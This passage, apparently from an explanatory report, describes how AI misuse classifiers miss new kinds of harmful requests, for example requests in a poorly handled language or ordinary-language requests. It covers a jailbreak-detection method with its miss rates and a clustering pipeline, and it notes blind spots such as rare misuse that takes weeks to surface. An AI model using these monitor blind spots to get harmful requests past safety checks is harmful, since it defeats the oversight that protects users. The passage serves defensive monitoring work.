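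A new kind of misuse, such as the 400 daily requests in a language that A handles badly, can lower the capture rate without any of these signs. The queue looks the same as before and A still catches as many planted requests of the old kinds, so waiting longer doesn't reveal the drop.

Retraining on reviewers' decisions may not help either, because those decisions cover only requests that already score highly. Carcillo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that changes in cases unlike the labelled ones can go unnoticed. They used 5 of the 100 daily checks on randomly chosen transactions, but this made fraud detection worse over their 60 days of data.

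Some developers run a separate search for unfamiliar misuse. Piet and colleagues took requests that had produced harmful answers, removed the harmful question from each, and tested whether the remaining text made a model answer ten other harmful questions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this test missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%, but the test found some new kinds that the detector had missed. The test can't find a harmful request that uses no jailbreak.

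*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for harmful subjects raised in ordinary language, which set off no alarm because their wording doesn't look like an attack. The security company Sangfor runs the search behind its own misuse classifier. The search measures how far each conversation is from the training data, groups the most unfamiliar ones, and sends any group of at least 30 to staff. Once staff confirm a new threat, an automated process writes training examples and retrains the classifier. A full update takes 16 to 24 hours, whereas it took a few days to two weeks by hand.

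The search could still be slow to find rare harm, since a new kind of misuse with two requests a day would take 15 days to form a group of 30. About 1% of the training data would also exceed the cut-off for unfamiliarity, so in traffic like the running example's, some 100,000 requests a day could exceed it, and staff would have to separate new kinds of harm from harmless new trends. Ming and colleagues report that in practice such gaps are found mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling getting through.
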